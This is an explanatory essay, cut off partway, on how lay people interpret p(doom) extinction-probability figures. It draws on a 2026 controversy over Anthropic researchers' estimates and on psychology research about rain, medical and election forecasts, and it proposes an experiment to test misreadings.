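# How the public reads p(doom): one-off probabilities and missing reference classes

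## What a p(doom) figure says

People who work on artificial intelligence use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", to mean a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. The figures vary widely. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer for the news site Axios, Scribner (2026) collected 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20 percent from the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, gave no number but thought doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner adds that no scientific method can settle the odds, so each figure is an opinion. Psychologists have studied how the public understands forecasts of single events, but mostly with weather, medicine and elections. Apparently, no published experiment has tested how lay people interpret a p(doom) figure.

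### Hubinger's post

For years these estimates circulated mainly among researchers and in interviews with them. They reached a mass audience on the night of 8 September 2026. That day Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) that would work for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable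 humans, and was not clearly on track to have one.

Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction.

### Frequency and credence

Someone who says that a fair die has a one-in-six chance of showing a four may mean a frequency, which is how often something happened, or would happen, in a set of cases. In 6,000 throws, about 1,000 will show a four. Or she may mean a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 100 percent. She is about 17 percent confident that the next throw will show a four. With a die the two numbers are the same, so nobody has to say which one they mean.

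A car insurer works with frequencies. Suppose 5,000 out of 100,000 drivers of a certain age, in a certain district and type of car, made a claim last year. The insurer treats the next such customer as a 5 percent risk. Those 100,000 drivers are the reference class, the set of cases in which the insurer counts claims. The insurer does not know whether this particular driver will crash and does not need to, because the premiums only have to cover the class as a whole.

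A horse race is different because the same horses will never run again on the same ground in the same weather. A punter who gives a mare a 20 percent chance has probably looked at her earlier races, but the 20 percent is his judgement about this afternoon's race, not a tally of past results. Another punter with the same form guide can say 30 percent without either of them having miscounted.

Hubinger's figure, like the punter's, expresses a belief. Humanity has never gone extinct, and there is no set of past decades in which companies raced towards superintelligence from which to calculate a frequency. His "I personally think" also marks the number as a belief. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, a reference page for newcomers, says that a p(doom) of 20 percent does not mean that doom has occurred in 20 percent of some reference class, or that a formal model produced the figure. A footnote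 there allows that one could, with caution, count species extinctions or causes of mass death instead. Researchers disagree about whether any such class fits. Hinton said more bluntly on CNN in August 2026 that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess."

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) takes this as a reason not to publicize such numbers. Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, argues that they come from no data, model or observation and consist mostly of prior belief and judgement. He is right that they are not based on frequencies, but he goes too far when he says that Hubinger had no evidence for his number. Hubinger cited the missing alignment plan and, in a follow-up post, said that AI systems were improving themselves faster than Anthropic had thought. Those are reasons to worry more, but they don't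 show why the figure should be 10 percent rather than 3 or 30.

There is still a case for using numbers, because a word like "optimist" can hide a lot of disagreement. *What is "p(doom)"?* illustrates this with an exchange from when Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked about her p(doom), she called herself an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said no, it was more like 15 percent.

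Statisticians and psychologists call a number like Hubinger's a single-event probability, meaning a probability given for one particular event without naming a class of similar cases. "A 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow" is also a single-event probability, but a meteorologist can name the class if asked, for example days with the same weather conditions. Hubinger could not name a class that his colleagues would agree on.

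### What a credence commits its holder to

A credence is an opinion, but it still constrains the person who holds it. The usual test is which bets they should consider fair. In the example from *What is "p(doom)"?*, somebody who gives a team a 20 percent chance of winning should consider odds of 4 to 1 against it fair, even if the two teams have never met. By their own estimate, a one-dollar bet on the team has a 20 percent chance of winning four dollars and an 80 percent chance of losing one, so they expect to break even. In general, the fair odds against an event with credence p are (1 − p)/p to 1, which is 9 to 1 for a credence of 10 percent.

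An ordinary bet on extinction doesn't work, because the winner could not collect if it happened. Instead, the worried party can take money now and repay it later if humanity survives. Ignoring interest, someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent should be willing to take $90 today in return for a promise to pay $100 in ten years, because he sees a 90 percent chance that he will have to repay. Someone who puts the chance near zero would want almost the full $100.

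People's choices should also reflect their credences. The world has roughly eight billion people, so a 10 percent chance that all of them die amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and an action that cuts the chance from 10 percent to 9 saves 80 million lives in expectation. Axios compared the warnings to Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. One objection is that a person who believes this should not be building the aircraft. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon's account of the answer he met inside Anthropic, which was that staff believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must get there first themselves. That position is coherent if their presence lowers the probability. It rests on a further credence about how much worse things would go without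 them, which outsiders cannot infer from the published 10 percent.

Finally, a credence has to fit with its holder's other credences. Nobody can put extinction within ten years at 10 percent and extinction within twenty at 8. The multiplication rule is more demanding. If all the danger comes from superintelligence, then

P(extinction this decade) = P(superintelligence this decade) × P(extinction this decade, given superintelligence).

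Someone who puts the chance of extinction from superintelligence above 10 percent, and the chance of superintelligence arriving in time at 50 percent, must think that extinction would follow in more than 20 percent of the cases where it does arrive. If the chance of arrival is 25 percent, that figure must be above 40 percent. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1920s and 1930s that a person who breaks rules like this can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose a bettor gives a mare a 20 percent chance of winning and an 85 percent chance of losing. He will pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if she wins and $85 for a ticket worth $100 if she loses, so he spends $105 and gets back $100 whether she wins or loses.

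Consistency is a low bar, however. One person can put extinction at 0.01 percent and another at 90, and both can be perfectly consistent.

### Why nobody can check the figure against a record

A weather forecaster's probabilities are also about single days, each of which comes only once, but she issues one every day. After a few years, anyone can gather all the days on which she said 30 percent and count how many were wet. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and outcomes over many forecasts. If she is well calibrated, it rained on about three in ten of her 30 percent days and about one in ten of her 10 percent days. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will often see anywhere from 25 to 35 wet days in a hundred 30 percent days, while over a thousand such days the usual range narrows to about 285 to 315.

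A person can build up a calibration score from forecasts of different kinds of events, such as elections, court rulings and football matches, and some of the people who state a p(doom) could do the same. A good score would be some reason to listen to them, though skill at questions that resolve in a few months may not carry over to an unprecedented event years away.

The extinction forecast itself would add almost nothing to a forecaster's track record. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to record the result. If humanity is still here in September 2036, a forecaster who said 10 percent will have given that outcome a 90 percent chance, and one who said 0.1 percent will have given it a 99.9 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, an observer who began undecided between the two would, after ten years, favour the second by only about 53 to 47. Observers can check some intermediate claims sooner,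 such as whether AI systems come to do most of the work of improving themselves, but a forecaster can be right about those and still badly wrong about extinction.

### What a bare figure leaves open

A listener who hears only "10 percent" does not know which event the speaker has in mind. *What is "p(doom)"?* reports Isaac King's complaint that some people count permanent dystopias and others only extinction, and that some count only disasters caused by misaligned AI while others include misuse by humans. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) define a catastrophic risk as one that affects something like a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery. An existential risk does not allow recovery, and includes permanent disempowerment and unremovable totalitarian rule as well as extinction. Hubinger wrote of killing all humans, which is about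 as narrow as the event can get. His colleague Samuel Marks, in reply, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The 25 percent that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Axios in 2025 was for things going "really, really badly", which is wider still. Without knowing how far the two events overlap, a reader can't tell whether Hubinger's 10 percent and Amodei's 25 percent reflect a disagreement.

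The deadline matters as much. Hubinger gave a decade and Coxon gave the end of this decade, which is much sooner. Many people who state a p(doom) give no date.

A p(doom) figure can also depend on conditions. In a follow-up post quoted in Hindustan Times' *We really believe AI could kill all humans*, Hubinger put the risk from present models as low and said he worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves. Amodei went further in a CNN interview that aired four days after Hubinger's post. According to the transcript in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Anderson Cooper asked for a percentage and Amodei declined to give one, because a 10 percent chance "sounds like it's a roll of the dice". He preferred to talk of a right path, on which the risk is very low, and a wrong one, on which it is higher than 10 percent. He is partly right, because a single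 figure can hide this difference. If the two paths are equally likely, risks of 1 percent on the right path and 19 percent on the wrong one average 10 percent, but so do risks of 10 percent on both, in which case the choice of path makes no difference. But Amodei gave no specific figures for the risk on each path or the likelihood of each, so his listeners learned less than they would have from a single figure.

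When a figure is quoted on its own, readers also tend to lose track of whose estimate it is. Hubinger wrote "we" when stating the belief that AI could kill everyone but "I personally" when giving the number, and Financial Express pointed out that Anthropic had assigned no official probability to extinction. Much of the press repeated the figure alongside his employer's name. The ">" is also easy to miss, though it makes the figure a lower bound, consistent with both 11 percent and 60 percent.

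Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, has shown how far these choices can move one person's answer. In 2023, tired of the confusion around the question, he answered several versions of it at once.

| Version of the question | Christiano's answer |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Those systems do not take over, but smarter AI that they build later does | 7% |
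| AI takeover by either route | 22% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, for other reasons such as war or terrorism | 9% |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI, for any reason | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

By "powerful AI" he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The last row is the sum of 22 percent for takeover, 9 percent for deaths without a takeover, and 15 percent for other outcomes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo. A reporter could fairly have given Christiano's p(doom) as 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent. None of these answers Hubinger's question, because Christiano's ten years start when powerful AI arrives, while Hubinger's started in September 2026, and "most humans"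 is a weaker condition than "all humans".

Christiano also wrote that only the 15 percent figure had much to do with his day job, and he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that. He might say 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, usually without having learned anything new. He advised readers to treat every figure as having half a significant digit.

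## How people read "30 percent chance of rain" and other one-off forecasts

When a forecaster gives a percentage without saying what it is a percentage of, listeners have to fill that in themselves. Rain forecasts are the easiest place to see how they do this, because Americans have heard rain probabilities in the mass media since 1965 and meteorologists can say, at least roughly, which interpretation is right. People may not interpret a forecast of extinction the way they interpret a forecast of rain, but the rain studies show what kinds of mistakes to look for.

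### What the forecaster means

The US National Weather Service defines the probability of precipitation as the chance that a measurable amount, at least 0.01 inch, falls at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period, normally 12 hours. The area is usually a county. With a 30 percent forecast, each resident has a 30 percent chance of rain at her own house. If the forecasts are well calibrated, it will rain there on about three in ten days with that forecast.

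Several American explainers break the number into two parts, among them one from WDRB, a television station in Louisville, Kentucky:

probability of precipitation = C × A

C is the forecaster's confidence that rain will fall somewhere in the area, and A is the share of the area that will get wet if it does. Multiplying them gives the chance of rain at a typical house, because the house can only get wet if rain falls somewhere in the area, and if it does, the house has a chance A of being under it. Very different days can have the same 30 percent forecast, since different values of C and A can have the same product.

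| | Scattered storms | A front that may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that rain falls somewhere in the county (C) | 100% | 50% |
| Share of the county that gets wet, if any rain falls (A) | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of rain at a typical house (C × A) | 30% | 30% |
| Chance that the whole county stays dry | 0% | 50% |

Someone planning a barbecue can treat the two days alike, but a county official who wants to know whether she will need any road crews can't. On the day of scattered storms, rain will fall on about 30 percent of the county, so a resident who thinks the forecast means "30 percent of the area" happens to be right. Most days are less clear-cut. AlabamaWX, a weather blog, quotes the Weather Service as saying that forecasters usually express a combination of confidence and coverage.

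Even people trying to explain the forecast can get this wrong. Live Science's *Rainy Weather Forecasts Misunderstood by Many* says that a 20 percent chance of rain leaves an 80 percent chance of no rain "anywhere in the forecast area", which treats the forecast as one for the whole county. By that reading, the county would have a 70 percent chance of staying completely dry on each of the two days in the table, but the actual chances are 0 and 50 percent.

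### The survey in five cities

In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, put the question to 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, and his team picked cities with very different experience of rain probabilities. They asked people to imagine a forecast of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" and to choose the most and the least appropriate of three interpretations:

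- It will rain tomorrow in 30 percent of the region.
- It will rain tomorrow for 30 percent of the time.
- It will rain on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow.

The team counted the "days" answer as correct. It is the only one of the three that allows for no rain tomorrow. Someone who chooses "time" or "region" is sure it will rain and unsure only about when or where.

| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media | Most popular reading |
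|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 | days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 | time |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s | time |
| Milan | 203 | no, only on the internet | time |
| Athens | 108 | no | time, by a small margin |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose days, a quarter chose time and a few chose region. In the European cities, only between a fifth and a third chose days, and people picked it as the worst answer more often than either of the others. One Milanese told the interviewers, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

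The team had expected people to learn the meaning from exposure. The New York results fit that expectation, but people in Amsterdam, where forecasts had included rain probabilities for 27 years, did not do noticeably better than people in cities without them. Across individuals, the share of a person's life spent with such forecasts correlated only weakly with choosing the "days" interpretation (r = 0.2). One reason may be that hardly anyone explained the numbers, and those who tried often added to the confusion. The Dutch meteorological institute's website described the percentages as the forecaster's degree of certainty, then gave a key in which 10 to 30 percent meant rain "almost nowhere" and 30 to 70 percent meant rain "in some places". Robert Mureau, who worked there, told the team that even meteorologists gave confused answers when asked.

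The team also asked people to explain the forecast in their own words. Many repeated it as "a 3 in 10 chance". Most of those who named a set of cases chose days, time or region, but several people in New York and Berlin thought that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 of every 100 clouds would be black. A young woman in Athens said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow," which fits a unique event better than any of the official options.

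Gigerenzer and colleagues concluded that people misunderstand rain forecasts because forecasters leave out the reference class. They recommended adding a sentence saying that in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction, at least a trace of rain falls the next day. They said this would easily reduce the misunderstandings, but their survey did not test the sentence.

### Is the number confusing, or the event?

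A generation earlier, Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) had given a different diagnosis in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts*. Some meteorologists wanted to drop probabilities from public forecasts because they believed people didn't understand them. Murphy and his co-authors replied that people could misunderstand either the probability or the event it refers to, and that earlier questionnaires had tested only their understanding of the event.

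Seventy-nine people, most of them students, joined the study through an advertisement in a campus newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. One question was what event a 30 percent forecast refers to. Only 39 percent gave the right answer, a 30 percent chance of rain at a particular point such as their own house, while 56 percent thought it was the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area. Hardly anyone thought it meant rain for 30 percent of the time or over 30 percent of the area.

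The same people had little trouble with the numbers. When asked what an 80 percent forecast means, 90 percent of them picked an 80 percent chance of rain over options such as "the odds in favor of precipitation are 80 to 1". Half the questionnaires worded the correct answer as a 20 percent chance of no rain. For a 20 percent forecast, 65 percent correctly picked odds of 8 to 2 against. Another 21 percent chose "on 10 occasions like this one, precipitation will occur exactly 2 times", which is wrong only because of the word "exactly".

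Removing the number did not help either. When the forecast said only that rain was "likely today", 28 percent identified the event correctly, compared with 39 percent for the numerical forecast, a difference too small to be statistically significant in this sample. Two-thirds of the group thought a numerical forecast more useful than a verbal one. The participants were mostly students who had answered an advertisement, though, and the error rate varied from group to group. In pre-tests with 236 people in four other cities, 51 percent chose the point reading, which is correct, and 43 percent chose the area reading.

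Gigerenzer and colleagues suggested two reasons why almost nobody in Eugene chose the time reading that was so popular in Europe two decades later: students may differ from the general public, and Murphy's two most popular options were longer and more carefully worded than the others. Those two options also contained the words "there is a 30% chance", so respondents who understood the forecast only as a chance could recognise their reading in them. The three options in the five-city survey didn't mention chance. Each described the forecast as a share of something, so respondents had to pick a share even if they had never thought of the forecast that way.

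The two groups also disagreed about what a rain probability is. In an earlier paper, Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler had defined it through betting. A forecaster who says 30 percent should be indifferent between three dollars for certain and ten dollars if it rains. On their definition, the forecast concerns this one situation, not a large collection of similar ones. Gigerenzer and colleagues answered that forecasters' accuracy is still measured by counting over many days. For rain, both sides can be right, since each forecast is a credence about tomorrow and also one entry in a long record. A p(doom) figure is a credence but not part of any such record.

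### Saying that it might not rain

Susan Joslyn, a cognitive psychologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues tested how more than 450 college students from the Pacific Northwest understood rain forecasts. The university summarised the three experiments in *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009). In the first, each student saw a forecast with a high or low chance of rain and a small picture of that chance, such as a cloud, a pie chart or a bar graph. The students then answered questions about how much of the time it would rain and over how much of the region. The correct answer to both was "can't tell from this forecast", and only 43 percent of the students gave it both times. Open-ended questions in the second experiment produced a similar rate.

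In the third experiment, students saw the usual chance of rain either alone, with a pie chart, or with the chance of no rain. Overall, 52 percent answered correctly, and students who also saw the chance of no rain were significantly less likely to answer incorrectly. A forecast that includes "70 percent chance of no rain" is hard to misread as meaning that rain will fall on 30 percent of the county.

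Joslyn told USA Today (2009) that people look for the simplest explanation, so they interpret the chance of rain as an amount of time or area. Keeping several possible outcomes in mind, each with its own likelihood and consequences, is hard, and settling on one makes the decision easier. Joslyn and Savelli (2021), in *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, use the term "deterministic construal error" for mistaking a statement of uncertainty for a statement of a fixed quantity.

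But her questions may have pushed students in that direction. "How much of the time will it rain?" suggests that rain is coming, and a student who wanted to be helpful could have written 30 percent without having believed it before being asked. This can't explain why stating the chance of no rain reduced errors, since all three groups answered the same questions, but it could well have raised the overall error rate.

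### Later studies and the wording of the answers

Other surveys have also found that many people misread rain forecasts. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, questioned 1,337 people in Britain and the United States. About three in ten thought the percentage meant the share of the time it would rain, and two in ten thought it meant the share of the region that would get rain.

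The same two psychologists, Juanchich and Sirota, later questioned how far such surveys can be trusted in *Not as gloomy as we thought* (2019). They cite a 2008 American survey by Rebecca Morss and colleagues, which asked two multiple-choice questions about rain forecasts with slightly different answer options. On one question 29 percent of respondents answered correctly, on the other 19 percent did, and only 7 percent got both right. If the two answers had been unrelated, about 5.5 percent (0.29 × 0.19) would have got both right by chance. Getting one question right was therefore a weak sign that a person would get the other right, which is surprising if both measured the same understanding.

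Juanchich and Sirota suspected that people rejected "it will rain on 30 percent of the days like tomorrow" because the sentence is awkward. They asked 92 Americans to rate how easy to understand, easy to imagine, useful and correct five readings of a 30 percent forecast were. The "days like tomorrow" reading came last on all four ratings. When rating how comprehensible it was, 34 percent of participants chose "absolutely incomprehensible", the most common answer. The harder people found it to understand and imagine, the less correct they thought it was.

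So the researchers wrote a new correct answer, based on how forecasters now work. A weather service runs its computer model many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the probability of rain comes mainly from the share of runs in which it rains. The new answer said that there would be some rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Of 114 new participants, 59 percent chose it, 20 percent chose region, 10 percent chose time and 12 percent wrote their own answer. Among those who chose a listed answer, 67 percent were correct, compared with 53 percent in an earlier study that asked the same kind of online sample the same question with the days wording.

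This weakens the 2005 result considerably. Some people in Amsterdam or Milan who seemed not to understand the forecast may have reasonably rejected an oddly worded answer. But some people misread the new wording too. In a pilot study with 121 people, Juanchich and Sirota asked what each answer counted. For the new answer, 60 percent said computer simulations, as intended, and 29 percent said forecasters. The main study did not offer "30 percent of meteorologists believe it will rain" as an option, so anyone who held that view could have chosen the new answer as the closest match. Some of the 67 percent may therefore have misread the forecast in another way.

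A second question in the same study avoids this difficulty by asking what is certain about tomorrow, given the forecast. In response, 73 percent said that it might not rain at all, 17.5 percent said it would certainly rain somewhere in the state, and 7 percent said it would certainly rain at some time. About a quarter therefore thought a 30 percent chance meant that some rain was certain. The participants were younger and better educated than the American population, so the proportion among the general public could be higher.

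Across the studies, a substantial minority of people interpret a chance as a definite amount of something. The size of that minority depends on the question, and the 2005 figures probably overstate it. Later work also casts doubt on the remedy Gigerenzer and colleagues proposed, which was to clarify the reference class. Juanchich and Sirota's review found that earlier attempts to do this had improved people's answers slightly, if at all.

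### Whether the misreading changes what people do

People can misunderstand what a percentage refers to and still use it sensibly. Gigerenzer and colleagues asked respondents how high the chance of rain would have to be for them to take an umbrella on a one-hour errand. Those who thought the percentage referred to days said 55.9 percent on average, compared with 53.5 percent for those who chose time and 50.6 percent for those who chose region. The differences are small but in the expected direction, since people who are sure of rain should take an umbrella at a lower percentage. In Joslyn's first experiment, too, students who got the questions wrong were more likely to plan on a hooded jacket or an umbrella.

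People can interpret the same probability differently. In a radio feature carried by Connecticut Public (2014), some people thought a 20 percent chance of rain meant you should definitely bring an umbrella, while others would have been surprised by a drizzle.

Joslyn and Savelli review evidence that people generally make better decisions with numerical probabilities than without them, and that this is as true of people with a high-school education or less as it is of graduates. In one study, Zimbabwean farmers with little or no formal schooling in mathematics chose crops and then spun a wheel whose sections were sized to match the chances of a wet and a dry year. Their choices improved as they went on. Words work less well than numbers. When researchers asked people to translate "likely" into a number, the answers ranged from 50 to 99 percent, and the answers for "possible" clustered around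 5 percent and 55 percent. Replacing "10 percent" with "it's possible" because the public misreads percentages would therefore make a forecast more ambiguous.

A person who misjudges what chance of rain warrants an umbrella finds out by evening and can adjust. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on a forecast of extinction, so a misreading of p(doom) could last as long as people remember the number.

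### Pills and elections

People also misread probabilities in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem, such as impotence or loss of interest. Many became anxious. He then began telling them that three to five out of every ten people he prescribed it to had such problems, which seemed to put them more at ease. When he finally asked patients how they had understood the original warning, he learned that many had thought something would go wrong in 30 to 50 percent of their own sexual encounters.

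The psychiatrist had been counting patients, while the patients had been counting their own encounters. Neither side had noticed, because the percentage made sense both ways. This is one doctor's recollection, with no comparison group or count of how many patients misunderstood, so it can show that the mistake happens but not how often. It also shows that listeners are likely to fill in the missing reference class with the one that matters most to them, which a patient draws from his own life rather than the doctor's caseload.

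People can misread election forecasts in a different way, because the chance of winning and the share of the vote are both percentages for the same candidate. Suppose polls put a candidate at 52 percent of the vote, and the forecast typically misses by about two points (a standard deviation of two points). She wins unless the forecast is too high by more than one standard deviation, so her chance of winning is about 84 percent. A reader who mistakes the 84 percent for her vote share will expect a landslide when the race is close.

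In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Sean Westwood, Solomon Messing and Yphtach Lelkes showed Americans forecasts of a hypothetical race and varied whether people saw the candidate's expected share of the vote, her chance of winning, or both. Those who saw a chance of winning became more certain of the result, and some gave that number when asked for the share of the vote. They made this mistake even though most people know that candidates rarely win 84 percent of the vote.

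### How people might misread "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone"

Nobody seems to have tested how the public interprets this sentence. The nearest thing to direct evidence is the September 2026 polls, which measured what people believed about the danger and how concerned they were. The answers don't show what people think the 10 percent is a percentage of. The rain, Prozac and election studies suggest three ways people might misread it, but these are only hypotheses.

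| What the listener may hear | The closest parallel | What she may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AI will kill a tenth of all people | Rain in 30% of the region | Deaths are certain, but most people survive |
| A tenth of AI experts believe that AI will kill everyone | "3 out of 10 meteorologists" | Nine in ten experts disagree |
| A tenth of AI systems will turn on us | A share of a patient's sexual encounters | The danger lies in particular products |

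On the first hypothesis, listeners take a 10 percent p(doom) to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity. That would be 800 million deaths, which is also the expected number of deaths from a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. But if AI kills a tenth of humanity, 7.2 billion people are sure to survive, whereas a 10 percent p(doom) means a 10 percent chance that nobody does. A listener who misunderstands the forecast this way might worry a great deal about her own safety and not at all about the end of humanity.

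The word "everyone" makes it harder to mistake the probability for the share of people affected than to mistake a chance of rain for the share of an area that gets wet. It often rains on only part of a county, but AI cannot kill everyone and leave nine-tenths of the population alive. Vaguer sentences, such as "the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent", are easier to misread this way. Grey and Segerie's definition of a catastrophic risk as one that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population could add to the confusion for readers who know it.

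Readers may more often take a 10 percent p(doom) to mean that a tenth of experts expect extinction. People in New York and Berlin gave the equivalent reading of a rain forecast without prompting, and 29 percent of the people in Juanchich and Sirota's pilot study took "30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts" to be a count of forecasters. News reports about p(doom) usually quote several researchers, which may encourage readers to think of the percentage as a vote. This misreading matters because very different opinions can produce the same average. If 100 researchers each put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, their average is 10 percent. If ten researchers are certain of extinction and ninety are certain it won't happen, the average is also 10 percent. A listener who imagines the second group will reasonably side with the ninety, but in the first group all 100 researchers see a one-in-ten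 chance of extinction.

Hubinger's 10 percent was the chance that AI kills all humans, including people who use the safest chatbot. A listener who takes it to mean that a tenth of AI systems will turn on people is, like the Prozac patients, counting the things she comes across herself. She uses chatbots, perhaps several, and may suppose that one in ten is dangerous. She might then conclude that she can protect herself by choosing the right company's product, or that engineers can find the dangerous ones and switch them off.

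People may make fewer mistakes with p(doom) than with rain forecasts, for two reasons. The most common misreading in Europe, that it will rain for 30 percent of the time, has no obvious equivalent, because extinction doesn't stop and start like rain. The correct reading is also easier to put into words. McGill University's explainer on rain forecasts lists as a common error the idea that a 60 percent forecast means the forecaster is 60 percent confident. For p(doom), almost the same reading is correct, since Hubinger was more than 10 percent confident that AI would kill everyone within ten years. People who can't understand "30 percent of the days like tomorrow" may have no trouble with "she is 10 percent sure".

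On the other hand, people hear rain forecasts almost daily, yet a quarter of Juanchich and Sirota's well-educated sample thought it would certainly rain. Most people have little or no practice with p(doom). Some people may also read the number as a plain prediction that AI will or won't kill everyone. Psychologists call this the outcome approach, which the next section covers.

### An experiment that could settle it

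A direct test would not be expensive. Researchers could give each person in a representative national sample one short news item in which an AI researcher states a p(doom), with the wording assigned at random. One group would read that she sees "a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within the next ten years". A second group would read the same sentence followed by "and a 90 percent chance that it does not", which is Joslyn's repair applied to AI. A third group would read that she is "10 percent sure that AI will kill everyone within the next ten years". Half of each group would see 40 in place of 10, and the second group's 90 would become 60 to match.

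Participants should first explain the sentence in their own words, before they see any answers that could influence them. Many would only repeat the percentage, as they do with rain, so the experimenters would also need specific questions. Following Joslyn, they could ask how many out of every 100 people the researcher says AI will kill, how many out of 100 AI experts believe that AI will kill everyone, and how many out of 100 AI systems will turn against people. Each question would need "can't tell from this statement" as an option.

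Because the stated number changes from 10 to 40, a person who turns the chance into a share of experts should answer 10 in one version and 40 in the other. Some rise would be reasonable even without a misreading, because one researcher being 40 percent sure is some evidence that her colleagues are worried too. The researchers running the study should therefore look for answers that match the stated number exactly, and compare them with the answers of a control group that reads the same item without a number. The control group would also show how many people write 10 or 40 because they like round numbers.

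A multiple-choice question should come only after this, with the correct reading and the three misreadings side by side. *Not as gloomy as we thought* shows that the researchers would first have to test the options on other people and rewrite them until all four were about equally easy to understand. Towards the end, everyone could answer the same kind of question about a 30 percent chance of rain, to see whether the people who misread one forecast also misread the other. The last questions would be about concern and policy, such as whether governments should halt the development of more powerful AI. If people who misread the number give much the same answers as those who read it correctly, the misreading matters about as little as it did for decisions about carrying an umbrella.

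The sample size needed depends on how common misreadings are. If 30 percent of people misread the plain sentence, about 300 people per wording would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 20 percent. If only 10 percent misread it, detecting a fall to 5 percent would take about 430 people per wording. An exact-match rate no higher than the control group's would count against all three hypotheses.

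## How people judge a forecast by a single outcome

For his doctoral thesis, *Conceptions of probability* (1983), Clifford Konold asked 16 undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts to think aloud about weather forecasts, a run of bad luck, and a bone that they could roll like a die. In a later article, *Informal Conceptions of Probability* (1989), he described a way of reasoning that some of them used, which he called the outcome approach. When he asked how probable something was, they tried to predict whether it would happen. Their answer amounted to a yes or a no, and they called it right or wrong once they knew the result.

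### What the students made of a 70 percent forecast

Konold asked students what it means when a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain. Several judged the number by how close it came to 100. One called it a positive figure, like a C in school. Another said of a chance that high, "I take that as fact." For them 100 meant yes, 0 meant no, and 50 meant the forecaster had no idea. One student said a 50/50 forecast would be strange because it would suggest that the forecaster "didn't really know what he was talking about".

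He then asked them to suppose it had stayed dry. Six students said the forecast must have been wrong. Two thought it had been right at first but the weather had changed afterwards. A 70 percent chance of rain leaves a 30 percent chance of a dry day, and neither answer allows for that.

Konold then described ten days with a 70 percent forecast, three of which stayed dry. A well-calibrated forecaster should expect that record, and three students recognized this. Nine called the forecaster only "pretty accurate", as if the dry days were misses. Konold asked eight of the nine what the forecaster should have said on the dry days, and all eight wanted a lower chance of rain, usually below 50 percent.

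The students were partly right. A forecaster who says 70 percent every day, in a place where it rains on 70 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing about tomorrow in particular. A forecaster who said 90 percent before the wet days and 10 percent before the dry ones would be more useful, but she could do that only if the two kinds of day looked different beforehand. The students seem to have assumed that they did.

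The same habit is clearer in the bone problem. Konold lettered the bone's six sides and rolled it a thousand times, and side D landed upright 375 times and side B 279 times. One student decided that B was the most likely, rolled the bone, got a B and said, "Oh, I was right." D was more likely, but she could not have learned that from one roll.

The study was small, and many of the students mixed the outcome approach with things they had learned in statistics courses. But Konold tested his account by predicting how students would answer a new set of problems and then interviewing 12 of them again, and he reported that the predictions held. He also defended the students, arguing that most uncertain situations in daily life never recur in the same form and call for a yes or a no, as when a juror has to decide whether a defendant is guilty. This defence applies better to extinction than to rain.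 A person who asks whether extinction will happen is at least thinking about the right event, but she is wrong to treat a 10 percent chance as a no.

### Forecasts near the ends and in the middle

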